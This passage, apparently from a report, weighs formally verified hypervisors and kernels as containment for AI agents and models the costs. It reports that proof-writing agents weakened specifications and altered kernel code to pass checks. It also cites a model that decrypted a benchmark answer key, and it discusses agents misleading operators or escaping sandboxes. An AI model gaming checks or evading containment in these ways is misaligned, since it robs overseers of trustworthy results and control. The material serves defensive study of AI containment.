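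The October fault that let a guest take over its host shows why this is useful. In SeKVM, an attacker who controlled the host's Linux kernel still couldn't access other guests' memory, because the proof already treats that kernel as hostile. But the kernel also runs the network card, so an AI agent that took it over could contact the outside world. SeKVM therefore protects other guests' data better than it contains an agent.

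Amazon followed a similar plan for its cloud service, but wrote the core from scratch. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program that controls all access to guests' memory, registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor still manages which virtual machines start and where they run, but it can affect a guest only through the engine. Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of the Rust language, leaving out features that would have made proofs harder.

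*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025. By the time the engine became generally available in 2026, Amazon Science put the figure at 330,000. Amazon has proved that the code is functionally correct, preserves confidentiality and integrity, terminates, and makes no memory errors. One contract covers a request by a virtual processor to switch itself on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine has to return a particular error and leave everything else unchanged.

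The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* says it covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) list managing virtual interrupts and some devices as future work. Amazon's announcements don't give the effort in person-years. The company plans to let outsiders inspect the source code and proofs, but until it does, customers have to rely mainly on Amazon's own account. Even so, Nitro is the strongest evidence that proof can work outside research, because it runs in a commercial cloud, on every machine that uses Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

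### A kernel proof written by AI agents

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT describe how they verified an existing kernel with a proof written by AI agents. The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like system for teaching, and its developers had not designed it with proof in mind. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, supports several processors at once, and includes a file system that has to survive power failures.

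The proof has about 1.6 million lines, of which tools generated 331,000 and agents wrote 1.27 million. It took 102 days, including the time spent developing the method. The researchers ran up to eight sessions of Claude Code at once and typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or shorter. Most were simple requests to finish one proof, and the researchers used the long ones to settle design questions.

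The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and a public model of the RISC-V processor, so the compiler is outside the trusted computing base. The main theorem describes what the system may print when a user types certain commands, across any number of power cycles. To prove it, the agents had to show that no user program can corrupt the kernel.

The theorem also covers a simple sandbox. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a version of seccomp to xv6 that blocks six system calls, including those that open files and stop other processes. A program in this sandbox can't change any file unless it inherits access to one that is already open. If the shop ran its test program this way, the program could not damage customers.csv. The researchers have not proved noninterference, so the proof doesn't rule out one process leaking data to another. They also have not proved that programs keep making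 progress.

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, plus one in the processor model and one in a tool that translates the model. One bug in xv6 bears directly on isolation. The kernel did not clear the processor's store of recent instructions before starting a program, so the program could run instructions left over from another. The researchers saw old instructions persist on a real RISC-V board, but the emulator that people normally use to run xv6 never showed this, so years of testing on it could have missed the bug.

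Claude subscriptions for the project cost less than $3,000, excluding rented machines and the researchers' time. If both researchers worked on nothing else for 102 days, their time came to about 0.56 person-years, worth $112,000 at the salary assumed above. A subscription may also cost much less than the computing it provides. The agents read 172 billion tokens from a cache, which alone would have cost $86,000 at an assumed price of $0.50 per million. The total is then between $17 and $30 per line of xv6, depending on how one prices the computing.

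| System | Lines of code proved | Lines of models and proof | Person-years | Cost per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 | About 200,000 | 10 to 20 | $230 to $460 |
| SeKVM (2021) | 3,800 | Not compared | 2 | $105 |
| Nitro Isolation Engine (2026) | Not announced | About 330,000 | Not announced | Unknown |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 | About 1.6 million | Up to 0.56 | $17 to $30 |

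The last column is only a rough comparison because the engineers proved different things about each system. xv6 lacks the noninterference proof that the others have, but its proof covers details of processors and devices that the seL4 proof assumes. The effort per line also fell before AI agents arrived, since later teams could reuse earlier methods.

### What the agents got wrong

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were good at filling in proofs but bad at choosing the concepts to build them from. In the file system work, the agents described every operation in terms of raw disk blocks, and the proofs became too complicated to finish. The researchers had to make the agents define files and directories first. Several times an agent spent days adding definitions without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers threw the work away and started again with a clearer request.

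The more worrying errors were in what the agents proved. One theorem was supposed to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it showed nothing about files users had saved. The proof assistant accepted the theorem because it was true under that assumption. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only near the end, when they asked whether every part of the project was complete.

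At other times, agents weakened a specification to make its proof easier. One agent could not prove a function correct because the function had a bug, so it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption. In response, the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files and had a program list every assumption behind the final theorem.

Those checks leave people with much less to read. The whole project has 1.6 million lines, but the statement of the main theorem depends on only 4,627 lines of definitions, excluding the processor model. Mistakes in the intermediate specifications usually do no harm, because the final proof fails if the parts don't fit together. But somebody has to read those 4,627 lines carefully. A model with goals of its own could deliberately put a mistake there that serves those goals.

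### Proving it again after a change

The effort of the first proof matters less if engineers have to repeat much of it whenever the code changes. Donaldson reports that when the seL4 team added a new way to handle replies between programs, updating the proofs took about a person-year. He quotes a 1979 critique by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who saw no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. Amazon's engineers have reported a related problem with more automatic tools: small, apparently unrelated edits can make a tool fail on code it had previously verified.

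For xv6, the agents made proof updates far less work. Any change to the source moves the addresses in the compiled kernel and breaks proofs that mention them. The researchers updated the proof to a new kernel version 26 times and could measure 25 of those updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours because the new code contained an extra check and the specification had to change as well.

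These updates were mostly smaller than the change to seL4, so 35 minutes and a person-year are not directly comparable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of their work. But the difference is so large that the effort required has probably fallen. If the laboratory changed its boundary every week, a year's updates would take 52 person-years at a person-year each, or about 30 hours of agent time at 35 minutes each.

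### How well AI proves seL4's theorems

Two other projects in 2026 measured how many of seL4's existing theorems a small, specially trained model could prove. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained AutoReal-Prover, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on explanations of individual proof steps. The model received each theorem with the relevant definitions and earlier results, then wrote a complete proof. Isabelle accepted its proofs for 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%). The previous best published result was 27.06%, but that was with GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems.

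*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) did better by letting the model work with the proof assistant, Isabelle, one step at a time. The model generates several possible next steps, and Isabelle tries each one. Other programs repair steps that almost work and discard any that lead to a claim with a counterexample. The system then continues from the most promising position. If the search gets stuck, the system calls Sledgehammer, an older tool that looks for a proof using known results.

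This system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in its seL4 test. An earlier trained model proved 88 of 1,077, about 8%. Experts needed 71.1% less effort to write proofs when they worked with the new system. If all 20 person-years of the seL4 project had gone into writing proofs, that reduction would have brought the total to under six. The real reduction would be smaller, since the team also wrote specifications and built tools.

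He and colleagues count about 20,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller supporting results) in seL4, and a complete proof needs all of them. If the system proved 77.6% of them, its rate in the tests, people would still have to prove about 4,500, probably including the hardest. The tests also use statements that experts had already chosen, with the right lemmas available. For a new kernel, somebody has to work out those statements first.

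He and colleagues also tried two general models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a lemma that takes an expert three steps. Both failed, and both cited results that did not exist. But the models reasoned for only about a minute and then had a few attempts at correction. The agents that later verified xv6 could run the proof assistant thousands of times and keep notes for one another, so the failure is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

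### Whether ordinary sandboxes can afford it

Optimists base their case mainly on recent progress. Donaldson spent years on formal methods before giving most of them up for fuzzing, which found real bugs in large programs when proofs could not. He now thinks that projects that once needed heroic effort might soon become mainstream, and he dates the change to the AI models of late 2025. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) reports that agents produced over 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs in a few weeks, covering about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures. A researcher supervised the agents but wrote none of the lines himself. AI is also making attacks cheaper, which makes a boundary without faults more valuable.

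Many sandbox parts are small enough for this to matter. The price of the xv6 proof gives a first estimate of what proofs for other software would cost, using assumed sizes for gVisor's Sentry and Linux.

| Software | Lines of code | Cost at $17 to $30 per line |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 7,000 | $120,000 to $210,000 |
| Tracekit Box's host software | 25,600 | $440,000 to $770,000 |
| gVisor's Sentry | 300,000 | $5 million to $9 million |
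| Linux | 30 million | $510 million to $900 million |

A large proof may take more work per line than a small one. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other projects that found that proof size grew with the square of the size of the statement being proved. If proof size also grew with the square of code size, Tracekit Box's software, which is almost four times the size of xv6, would need about 15 times as much proof, and the estimates for gVisor and Linux would be far too low. Linux also changes every day, and nobody has a complete specification for it.

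The need for expertise is another reason for doubt. The prompts for xv6 came to 160,000 words, about three times the length of the resulting paper, and the two people who wrote them are specialists in operating systems and verification. They recognised when an agent was on the wrong track, which most companies' engineers could not do. Even when agents write proofs at low cost, someone still has to write and understand the specification, which Donaldson considers harder than advocates of formal methods have claimed.

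Doubts about the value of formal proofs are justified for containers and process restrictions. Verifying Sandlock's 7,000 lines, for example, would establish little about isolation, because Sandlock relies on the whole host kernel to enforce its rules. Engineers could instead follow SeKVM and put a small verified core beneath Linux. A core of a few thousand lines already looks affordable for a large laboratory. Even at seL4's highest cost per line, a core the size of SeKVM's would cost about $1.7 million, or 17 cents per run if spread over 10 million runs in one year.

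An individual developer couldn't afford such a proof, but can rent a virtual machine on Graviton5, where Amazon has already paid for one and spread the cost over its customers. The proof helps keep the developer's agent out of other customers' machines but, like any shared audit, can't cover the developer's own settings.

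## What a proof of isolation leaves out

A proved boundary can fail even if the proof assistant checked every step correctly. The specification may omit something the operator cares about, or the hardware may behave differently from its model. An attack may also start in code outside the proof, or someone may misconfigure the proved component.

### Gaps in the specification

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a checker that runs on seL4 and decides which requests to allow. The paper assumes, among other things, that seL4's specification is the right one. The seL4 proof shows that the C code does what the specification requires, but like any proof against a specification, it can't show that the specification captures what people wanted.

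For a range of commands, the xv6 theorem specifies exactly what the console may print. However, once a user starts an unverified program in the seccomp sandbox, the theorem allows any output until the next power cycle, because the program can still write to the console. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge this exception, which is reasonable in a teaching system. But if the program were an AI agent, the console would be its channel to the operator. The theorem would still hold if the agent printed a false test result or persuaded the operator to copy a file out of the sandbox.

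The theorem, which took 1.6 million lines to prove, also limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze on starting would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can rule this out by running xv6 in an emulator and typing a command, which takes a few seconds.

### Hardware that differs from its model

The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true for the seL4 theorems to apply. One assumption is that the processor works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions.

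Speculative execution can break this assumption even on a processor that works as designed. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and starts on them before confirming that the program may run them. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that exploit traces the discarded work leaves in the cache. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on many processors. A noninterference proof based on a model with no cache does not rule out such leaks, even though the proof is valid.

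seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that its hardware model includes every channel through which information could pass. The project writes that it knows this to be false. The proof covers all channels through data stored in the kernel but doesn't cover timing.

Amazon deals with part of this problem by design. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, customers' virtual machines never share the small caches closest to each processor core. The best-known attacks therefore can't use those caches to pick up leaked information, though two machines might still slow each other down through parts they do share, such as the connection to main memory. Confidential virtual machines have side channels too. AMD's *SNPeek* responds to researchers who released a toolkit for measuring these channels on AMD's processors from a hostile hypervisor. AMD judged that all the techniques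 were of an already known kind, but that doesn't protect a customer who bought the feature to keep secrets from the hypervisor.

Memory can also fail, because it stores each bit as an electric charge, and rapidly rereading one row of cells can disturb the charge in the next row until a bit flips. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, Google researchers used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to take control of a Linux kernel from an ordinary program. In the example with four pages, guest B's table is 0100. If the last bit flips, the table becomes 0101 and B can reach A's page 4. The proof showed that none of the four operations could cause this change, but a bit flip changes the table without using any of them. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, which makes the attack harder but not impossible.

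The model of the hardware can also be wrong. One of the bugs the xv6 project found was in the official RISC-V model, so until the researchers fixed it, their proof was about a slightly different processor from the intended one. Their theorem also assumes that writes to memory become visible in the order a processor core made them. The RISC-V standard allows chips that reorder writes, and the theorem doesn't apply to those.

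### Code outside the proof

The seL4 proof starts from a kernel that is already in memory and in a consistent state, so it doesn't cover the roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code that get it there. If that code left a page of the kernel's memory in a program's page table, the invariant would be false at the start and the induction would have no valid base case. The proof also leaves out about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors, mainly the code that enters and leaves the kernel. The developers reviewed both parts by hand and once proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct against a detailed specification.

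The xv6 proof shows that these gaps are not inevitable, although it leaves others.

| Part of the system | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Checked by an automatic tool on some processors, otherwise trusted | Outside the trusted computing base |
| Assembly code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Start-up code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Address translation hardware and its cache | Assumed to work and the kernel to manage it correctly | Modelled, and the kernel's use of it proved |
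| Devices that write to memory directly | Assumed absent or well behaved | Proved for a model of one disk controller |
| Leaks through stored data | Proved absent from the kernel | Not proved |
| Leaks through timing | Not covered | Not proved |

For AI work, the most important gap in the proof concerns devices that write to memory directly, because they include GPUs and most network cards. If a driver gives such a device the wrong address, the device can overwrite the kernel. According to a reply on the seL4 mailing list, seL4 doesn't prevent this, and whoever builds a system has to check the assumption that it won't happen there. Without an IOMMU, the hardware that limits which addresses a device can use, the builder has to trust both the driver and the device. A laboratory that put a GPU inside an seL4 sandbox therefore couldn't rely on the kernel's proof alone.

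Amazon's proof has a similar gap for now. In December 2025, Mulligan announced that the Nitro Isolation Engine behaves as specified "for all operations". The later summary by Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) describes a narrower proof, which covers the main requests for managing virtual machines but only some of the code that handles aborts, the errors a processor raises when, for example, a guest touches memory it can't reach. The proof doesn't yet cover the management of PCI devices, which include most network cards and GPUs. Amazon may have added operations after the announcement, or the announcement may have been loosely worded. Either way, a customer should ask for the current list of proved operations. Saidi adds that the proof assumes a correct Rust compiler, so a compiler error could undermine it.

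The rest of the Nitro Hypervisor, which creates and schedules the virtual machines, is also unproved. As Amazon Science explains, this software can access a guest only through the engine, so a bug in it shouldn't expose one customer's data to another. But an operator containing an AI agent also needs to be able to shut down the agent's machine if a monitor raises an alarm, and that order has to pass through the unproved software.

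### The wrong settings

The access checker on seL4 separates the mechanism from the policy, which is the list of who may do what. Engineers verify the mechanism once and needn't repeat the work when the policy changes, but a verified checker will still enforce a bad policy. If the shop's engineer lists the customer records folder by mistake, the agent gets the records even though the checker is proven to follow the list. The checker also depends on an unverified program to establish who is making a request. seL4 prevents a faulty version of that program from corrupting the checker, but presumably not from reporting the wrong identity.

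Abdollahi and colleagues make a similar assumption for Airlock, their design with two confidential virtual machines. They trust the user to choose the right policies, and exclude any misuse of remote services that the policies permit. A verified hypervisor would not have kept agents off the internet in the hacking exercises that Irregular connected to it by mistake, because the settings allowed the connection they used.

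### How much doubt remains

A proof doesn't reduce the failure probability to zero. Suppose a proof depends on k assumptions, and the operator thinks that assumption i is false with probability aᵢ. Then the probability that at least one is false is no greater than

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ.

seL4's list has seven assumptions about the system. One of them, that the model includes every channel for leaks, is known to be false and matters only for confidentiality. If an operator thinks each of the other six has a 0.1% chance of being false, there is up to a 0.6% chance that the proof doesn't apply to the operator's machine. This isn't a failure rate per attempt, because a false assumption may be harmless, or may let a skilled agent through every time. But it is far too high for an operator to cite the proof as evidence that the boundary fails only once in 10 million attempts.

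Even so, the proof leaves the operator much better off, because checking six short assumptions is far easier than checking thousands of lines of code for every possible mistake. Many assumptions can also be tested. Amazon's engineers, for example, generated a runnable program from their specification and used it to test whether the real engine conforms. Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Isabelle/HOL*, a reprint of an Amazon article, reports that seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code. The developers have an interest in that claim, but the kernel is widely used and anyone can inspect it, so a serious counterexample would probably have become known.

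### Is containment uncomputable?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that total containment is impossible in principle. The paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Containing it would then require determining whether the program it runs will harm people, and no procedure can do that for every program.

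No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will harm people. The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a procedure, Harm, always finishes and gives the correct answer. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T sealed off from everything else, then harms people. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so applying Harm to it would reveal whether T ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every T, so Harm can't exist.

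This part of the argument is sound, and it applies to many properties besides harm. By Rice's theorem (1953), which the same construction proves, no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces that proof as part of its argument that nobody can verify the alignment of an AGI.

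The assumption that a superintelligence can run any program is close enough to the truth, even though real computers have finite memory. In principle, a finite machine can be checked by following it until it stops or returns to an earlier state. But 4 GB of memory holds about 34 billion bits and so has 2 to the power of 34 billion possible states, and Donaldson notes that exhaustive checking quickly becomes infeasible even for much smaller systems.

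A hypervisor can contain a program without predicting what it will do, so the argument is wrong to treat containment as a matter of prediction. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the result makes "the containment algorithm unusable", but he means an algorithm that has to judge what the AI will do. When guest B requests page 4, the hypervisor checks whether the page is free, regardless of which program made the request or why. The proof about the four pages covered any number of requests in any order, so it holds for every program that could run in the guest, including programs nobody can analyse.

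Alfonseca and colleagues show that no single procedure can sort all programs into harmful and harmless, but a proof of isolation has to establish only one statement, that no program inside the boundary can change a given file. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because it exempts properties that everything has, and every combination of the boundary and a program has this one. The xv6 theorem is an example, since its guarantee about files covers any unverified program that a user runs in the sandbox.

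Constraining what a program can do also gets around later impossibility results. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) finds that the safety of agents is decidable only under a set of constraints, and that lifting any one of them makes it undecidable. For example, a test that looks for dangerous behaviour in a program's first s steps always finishes, but it misses a "slow copy" of a dangerous program that wastes s steps before behaving the same way. A sandbox can enforce the constraint that makes the problem decidable by stopping every program after s steps. The operator then doesn't need to detect the slow copy, as long as the program can't save its progress for the next run.

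*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title, and adds that even a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem would extend the limit by only one level. A gatekeeper can still keep out every harmful program, but it must then reject some harmless ones. Operators already accept the same kind of loss when a sandbox blocks useful actions.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a milder reply from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says that the paper's argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of AI safety.

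Part of the original conclusion still holds, because Alfonseca and colleagues wanted to prevent harm to people, and a boundary limits only access. No general test can determine whether an arbitrary patch from the shop's agent is harmless. A proof supplied with the patch covers only the properties the shop knew to ask for.

### Proving that an AI system's effects are safe

Some researchers also want proofs of harmlessness, and not just for software. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that the only way to guarantee control of powerful AI is to build systems that provably meet requirements written by people. AI would do the hard work of finding proofs, and simple programs would check them. Hardware would run only software that had a valid proof.

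In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and others set out a general scheme with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

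The claim that AI would soon be able to find long proofs looks much stronger now than it did in 2023, because AI agents have since written most of the xv6 proof. But xv6 is a short program in which every instruction has a defined meaning, while a language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that researchers could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which would be easier to verify, but nobody has yet done this for a large language model. A verifier could instead check each action the model proposes, as a proof checker does with a patch, and nobody would need to understand the model.

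Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as far as those symbols describe the world accurately. He argues that the threats people worry about most involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complex to model in the necessary detail. Even with a perfect model, someone would need to measure the starting conditions well enough to use it.

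If an AI system controls a machine for making DNA, engineers could prove that the machine never makes a sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, because that only requires comparing strings of letters. Proving that it never makes anything that could cause disease would require a formal model of how any possible sequence affects a living person, which nobody is close to having.

The proponents reply that they promised only guarantees relative to a stated model, not certainty about the world, and that the model needn't describe everything. Engineers can design it so that anything it can't predict counts as dangerous. For the DNA machine, they could approve a list of sequences known to be harmless and prove that the machine makes nothing else. Dalrymple and co-authors also suggest monitoring a running system for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a safe fallback if any appear.

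This is a good reply for narrow tasks. Engineers already certify aircraft using simplified models with safety margins, and approved lists work in the same way. But the more the model treats as dangerous, the less the AI system is allowed to do. A general assistant that advises, writes to and negotiates with people affects the world mainly through their reactions. A pessimistic model of those reactions would forbid nearly everything the assistant is meant to do.

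The remaining doubt about the model also limits the guarantee. If a proof shows that, under the model, the chance of harm is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the operator can't claim that the chance of harm is much below 1%. The seL4 project describes the same limit for its own proofs, which always rest on some assumptions about the physical world that people have to validate by other means. But manufacturers build processors to follow a written design and test them against it, while people and living cells have no such design to test a model against.

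The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds Donaldson's current project, Keystone, to build formally verified software for running language models. The project aims to verify the software around the model, not the effects of the model's answers. That software has a definite specification, which suggests that proof is more likely to succeed there first.

### Which claims a proof can settle

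A proof is most useful for claims about what a program can reach, because those claims hold whatever the program tries to do, so the operator doesn't need to know the attempt rate q or how skilled the system is. Claims about what people intended or how they will react depend on facts that no specification of the boundary contains.

| Claim about the shop's agent | Can a proof settle it? | What the operator still has to check |
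|---|---|---|
| It can't read or change another virtual machine's memory | Yes, if the hardware matches its model | Hardware faults, direct memory access by devices, and any operations not yet proved |
| It can't change customers.csv | Yes, for a verified kernel or hypervisor | That the settings exclude the file |
| It can't leak a secret through stored data | Yes, apart from permitted exceptions | Whether the exceptions are acceptable |
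| It can't leak a secret through timing | Not on ordinary processors | Which hardware it shares, and with whom |
| It can't misuse an approved website | Only if the site's functions have a complete specification | What the site allows, and whether that has changed |
| Its patch calculates totals correctly | Yes | That the specification says what "correctly" means |
| Its patch won't mislead customers | No | The patch itself, by human or model review |
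| It won't try to get out | No, for today's language models | Its behaviour in tests, which may not predict its behaviour in use |

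## Calculating how much verification a system warrants

A proof can show that the shop's agent cannot change customers.csv, but the proof may cost more than the file is worth. To decide whether to pay for the proof, an operator has to compare the cost of each level of containment with the harm it would prevent.

Suppose an agent runs N times a year. With an attempt rate of q and a failure probability of p, the operator should expect N × q × p breaches a year. If each breach does H dollars of harm and the containment costs C dollars a year, the total yearly cost is

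C + N × q × p × H.

The operator should choose the level of containment with the lowest total. C has to include lost tasks, staff time and delay as well as engineering. A better boundary is worth buying if it costs less than the harm it prevents, so moving from level 1 to level 2 pays when

C₂ − C₁ < N × q × (p₁ − p₂) × H.

### Three boundaries

The figures in this example are fictitious. An agent makes 100 attempts a year to exceed its limits. An ordinary container costs $0.1 million a year and fails in 30% of attempts, a hardened virtual machine costs $1 million and fails in 3%, and a formally verified boundary costs $10 million and fails in 0.3%. The table gives the total yearly cost of each.

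| Harm per breach | Ordinary container | Hardened virtual machine | Verified boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0.4 million | $1.03 million | $10 million |
| $100,000 | $3.1 million | $1.3 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | $30 million | $4 million | $10.3 million |
| $10 million | $300 million | $31 million | $13 million |
| $100 million | $3 billion | $301 million | $40 million |

The virtual machine costs $0.9 million more than the container and prevents 27 breaches a year, so it is worth the money if a breach does more than about $33,000 of harm. The verified boundary costs another $9 million and prevents 2.7 more breaches, so a breach must do more than about $3.3 million of harm to justify it.

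Both thresholds depend on how many attempts the agent makes each year and on the price of verification. With one attempt a year instead of 100, they would be 100 times higher. If AI-written proofs cut the cost of the verified boundary to $2 million, its threshold would fall to about $370,000.

The formula counts the full harm for every breach, which makes sense for a database that an agent can wreck again after an engineer restores it. But some harm can happen only once, such as the theft of a secret design. The operator then needs the probability of at least one breach, which over 100 independent attempts is almost 100% for the container, 95% for the virtual machine and 26% for the verified boundary. The virtual machine lowers this probability so little that it is never the best choice. The operator should keep the container if the harm is below about $13 million and otherwise use the verified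 boundary.

### Checking the system as well

An operator can also lower q by checking the AI system itself. An audit might measure how often the system exceeds its limits, and the developer might then retrain it or give it clearer instructions. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year and cuts the number of attempts from 100 to 10. If each breach does $100 million of harm, the totals are as follows.

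| | Without the audit | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened virtual machine | $301 million | $33 million |
| Verified boundary | $40 million | $15 million |

The audited system in a virtual machine and the unaudited one behind a verified boundary both lead to 0.3 breaches a year, but the first costs $3 million and the second $10 million. At this level of harm, it's best to buy both the audit and the verified boundary.

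Each kind of checking makes the other less valuable. Without the audit, replacing the virtual machine with the verified boundary prevents 2.7 breaches a year, but with the audit it prevents only 0.27. The verified boundary is therefore worth buying only if a breach costs more than $33 million, compared with $3.3 million without the audit. At $10 million per breach, an operator who has bought the audit would pay $6 million in total with the virtual machine and $12.3 million with the verified boundary.

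Anthropic treats containment and oversight as substitutes when it says that a tight perimeter lets an operator supervise less. It publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. Where no such boundary is available, the company relies more on the model's own defences. But it also says that defences should complement each other.

Testing a dangerous system requires a boundary, and the log of refused requests then provides evidence about q. Boundaries and audits also prevent different harms. A verified boundary does not stop a shop from deliberately installing a misleading checkout page that the agent wrote, but an audit may reveal that the agent tends to write such pages.

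A strong boundary also limits the loss if the audit is wrong. Anthropic reports that a Claude model identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. A system may well recognise an audit, then, and behave better during it than in use. If the audit in the example had no real effect, the total with the virtual machine would be $303 million instead of $33 million. With the verified boundary, it would be $42 million instead of $15 million.

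This possibility can reverse the choice between the audit and the proof. The virtual machine with the audit is $7 million cheaper than the verified boundary alone, but a worthless audit would add $270 million, so the verified boundary alone is the better choice if the audit has more than a 2.6% chance of being worthless. The proof might not apply to the operator's machine either. If it doesn't, and the verified boundary is then no better than the virtual machine, that also adds $270 million. The operator should therefore prefer the proof only if the chance that the audit is worthless exceeds the chance that the proof doesn't apply by at least 2.6 percentage points.

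An audit can also remove only attempts that the virtual machine would have stopped anyway. Suppose 97 of the 100 attempts are simple errors that the virtual machine always stops, and the other three are skilled attacks that always succeed. An audit that eliminates 90 of the errors cuts the attempt rate tenfold but prevents no breaches, because the virtual machine's failure probability per attempt rises from 3% to 30%. Auditors therefore need to count skilled attempts separately.

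### The Gordon-Loeb model

The best-known general version of this calculation is in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, where Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. In their model, the company can spend any amount instead of choosing between a few levels.

In their model, an attack occurs with probability t and succeeds with probability v if the company spends nothing more on security. A successful attack costs λ dollars. With L = t × λ, the expected loss is v × L. Spending z dollars lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), so the net benefit is

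[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar spent on security helps, but less than the one before, and that no finite amount makes the information perfectly safe. The company should stop spending when the next dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected loss.

One of the two families of functions they studied is S = v / (αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. If β is 1, α is 0.00001, v is 1 and L is $400,000, the first $100,000 of spending halves the probability of a breach and cuts the expected loss by $200,000. A second $100,000 would lower the probability only from a half to a third, cutting the expected loss by about $67,000. The best amount to spend is $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss without any spending.

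For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. The number comes from a simple case in which every dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion, so that S = v × exp(−kz). The total of spending and expected loss is then lowest at z = ln(kvL) / k. As a share of the expected loss, this is

ln(x) / x, where x = kvL.

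The share is largest when x = e, where it equals 1/e. If security spending is less effective than that, it prevents too little harm to justify a large outlay, and if it is more effective, a small outlay prevents most of the harm.

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, credit Baryshnikov and Lelarge with independent proofs that the rule applies more broadly. It holds whenever each additional dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same percentage as the previous dollar, or a smaller one. This property is called log-convexity.

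Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information doesn't always warrant the most spending. In their second family of functions, with the same α and L, protection pays only when v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range there is little to gain, and above it a worthwhile improvement costs too much. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) describes the same pattern, with no investment at either extreme. Gordon and Loeb's example is a company's plan to sell one of its businesses. So many people may know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost more than the secret is worth. Similarly, if an agent has to browse the whole internet, it may be cheaper to keep secrets away from it than to stop it from leaking them.

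### Where the 37% rule fails

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but for which the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one assumption about smoothness, he could raise that amount to nearly 100%. He credits Hausken with the first counterexamples, which depart further from the original assumptions.

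Willemson started from threats that a company can eliminate completely for a fixed sum. Suppose the expected loss is $1 million and a $990,000 repair removes the threat. If half the money removes only half the threat, every dollar spent saves slightly more than a dollar, so the company should pay for the whole repair, which costs 99% of the expected loss.

The choice between three boundaries is also an exception to the rule. If a breach does $40,000 of harm, the container leaves an expected loss of $1.2 million a year. The 37% rule would limit further spending to about $440,000, which isn't enough to move to another boundary. But moving to the virtual machine costs $900,000, or 75% of the expected loss, and prevents $1.08 million of harm. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that their result assumes no lumpy or fixed costs. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on how to use the model, also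 notes that the rule doesn't always hold.

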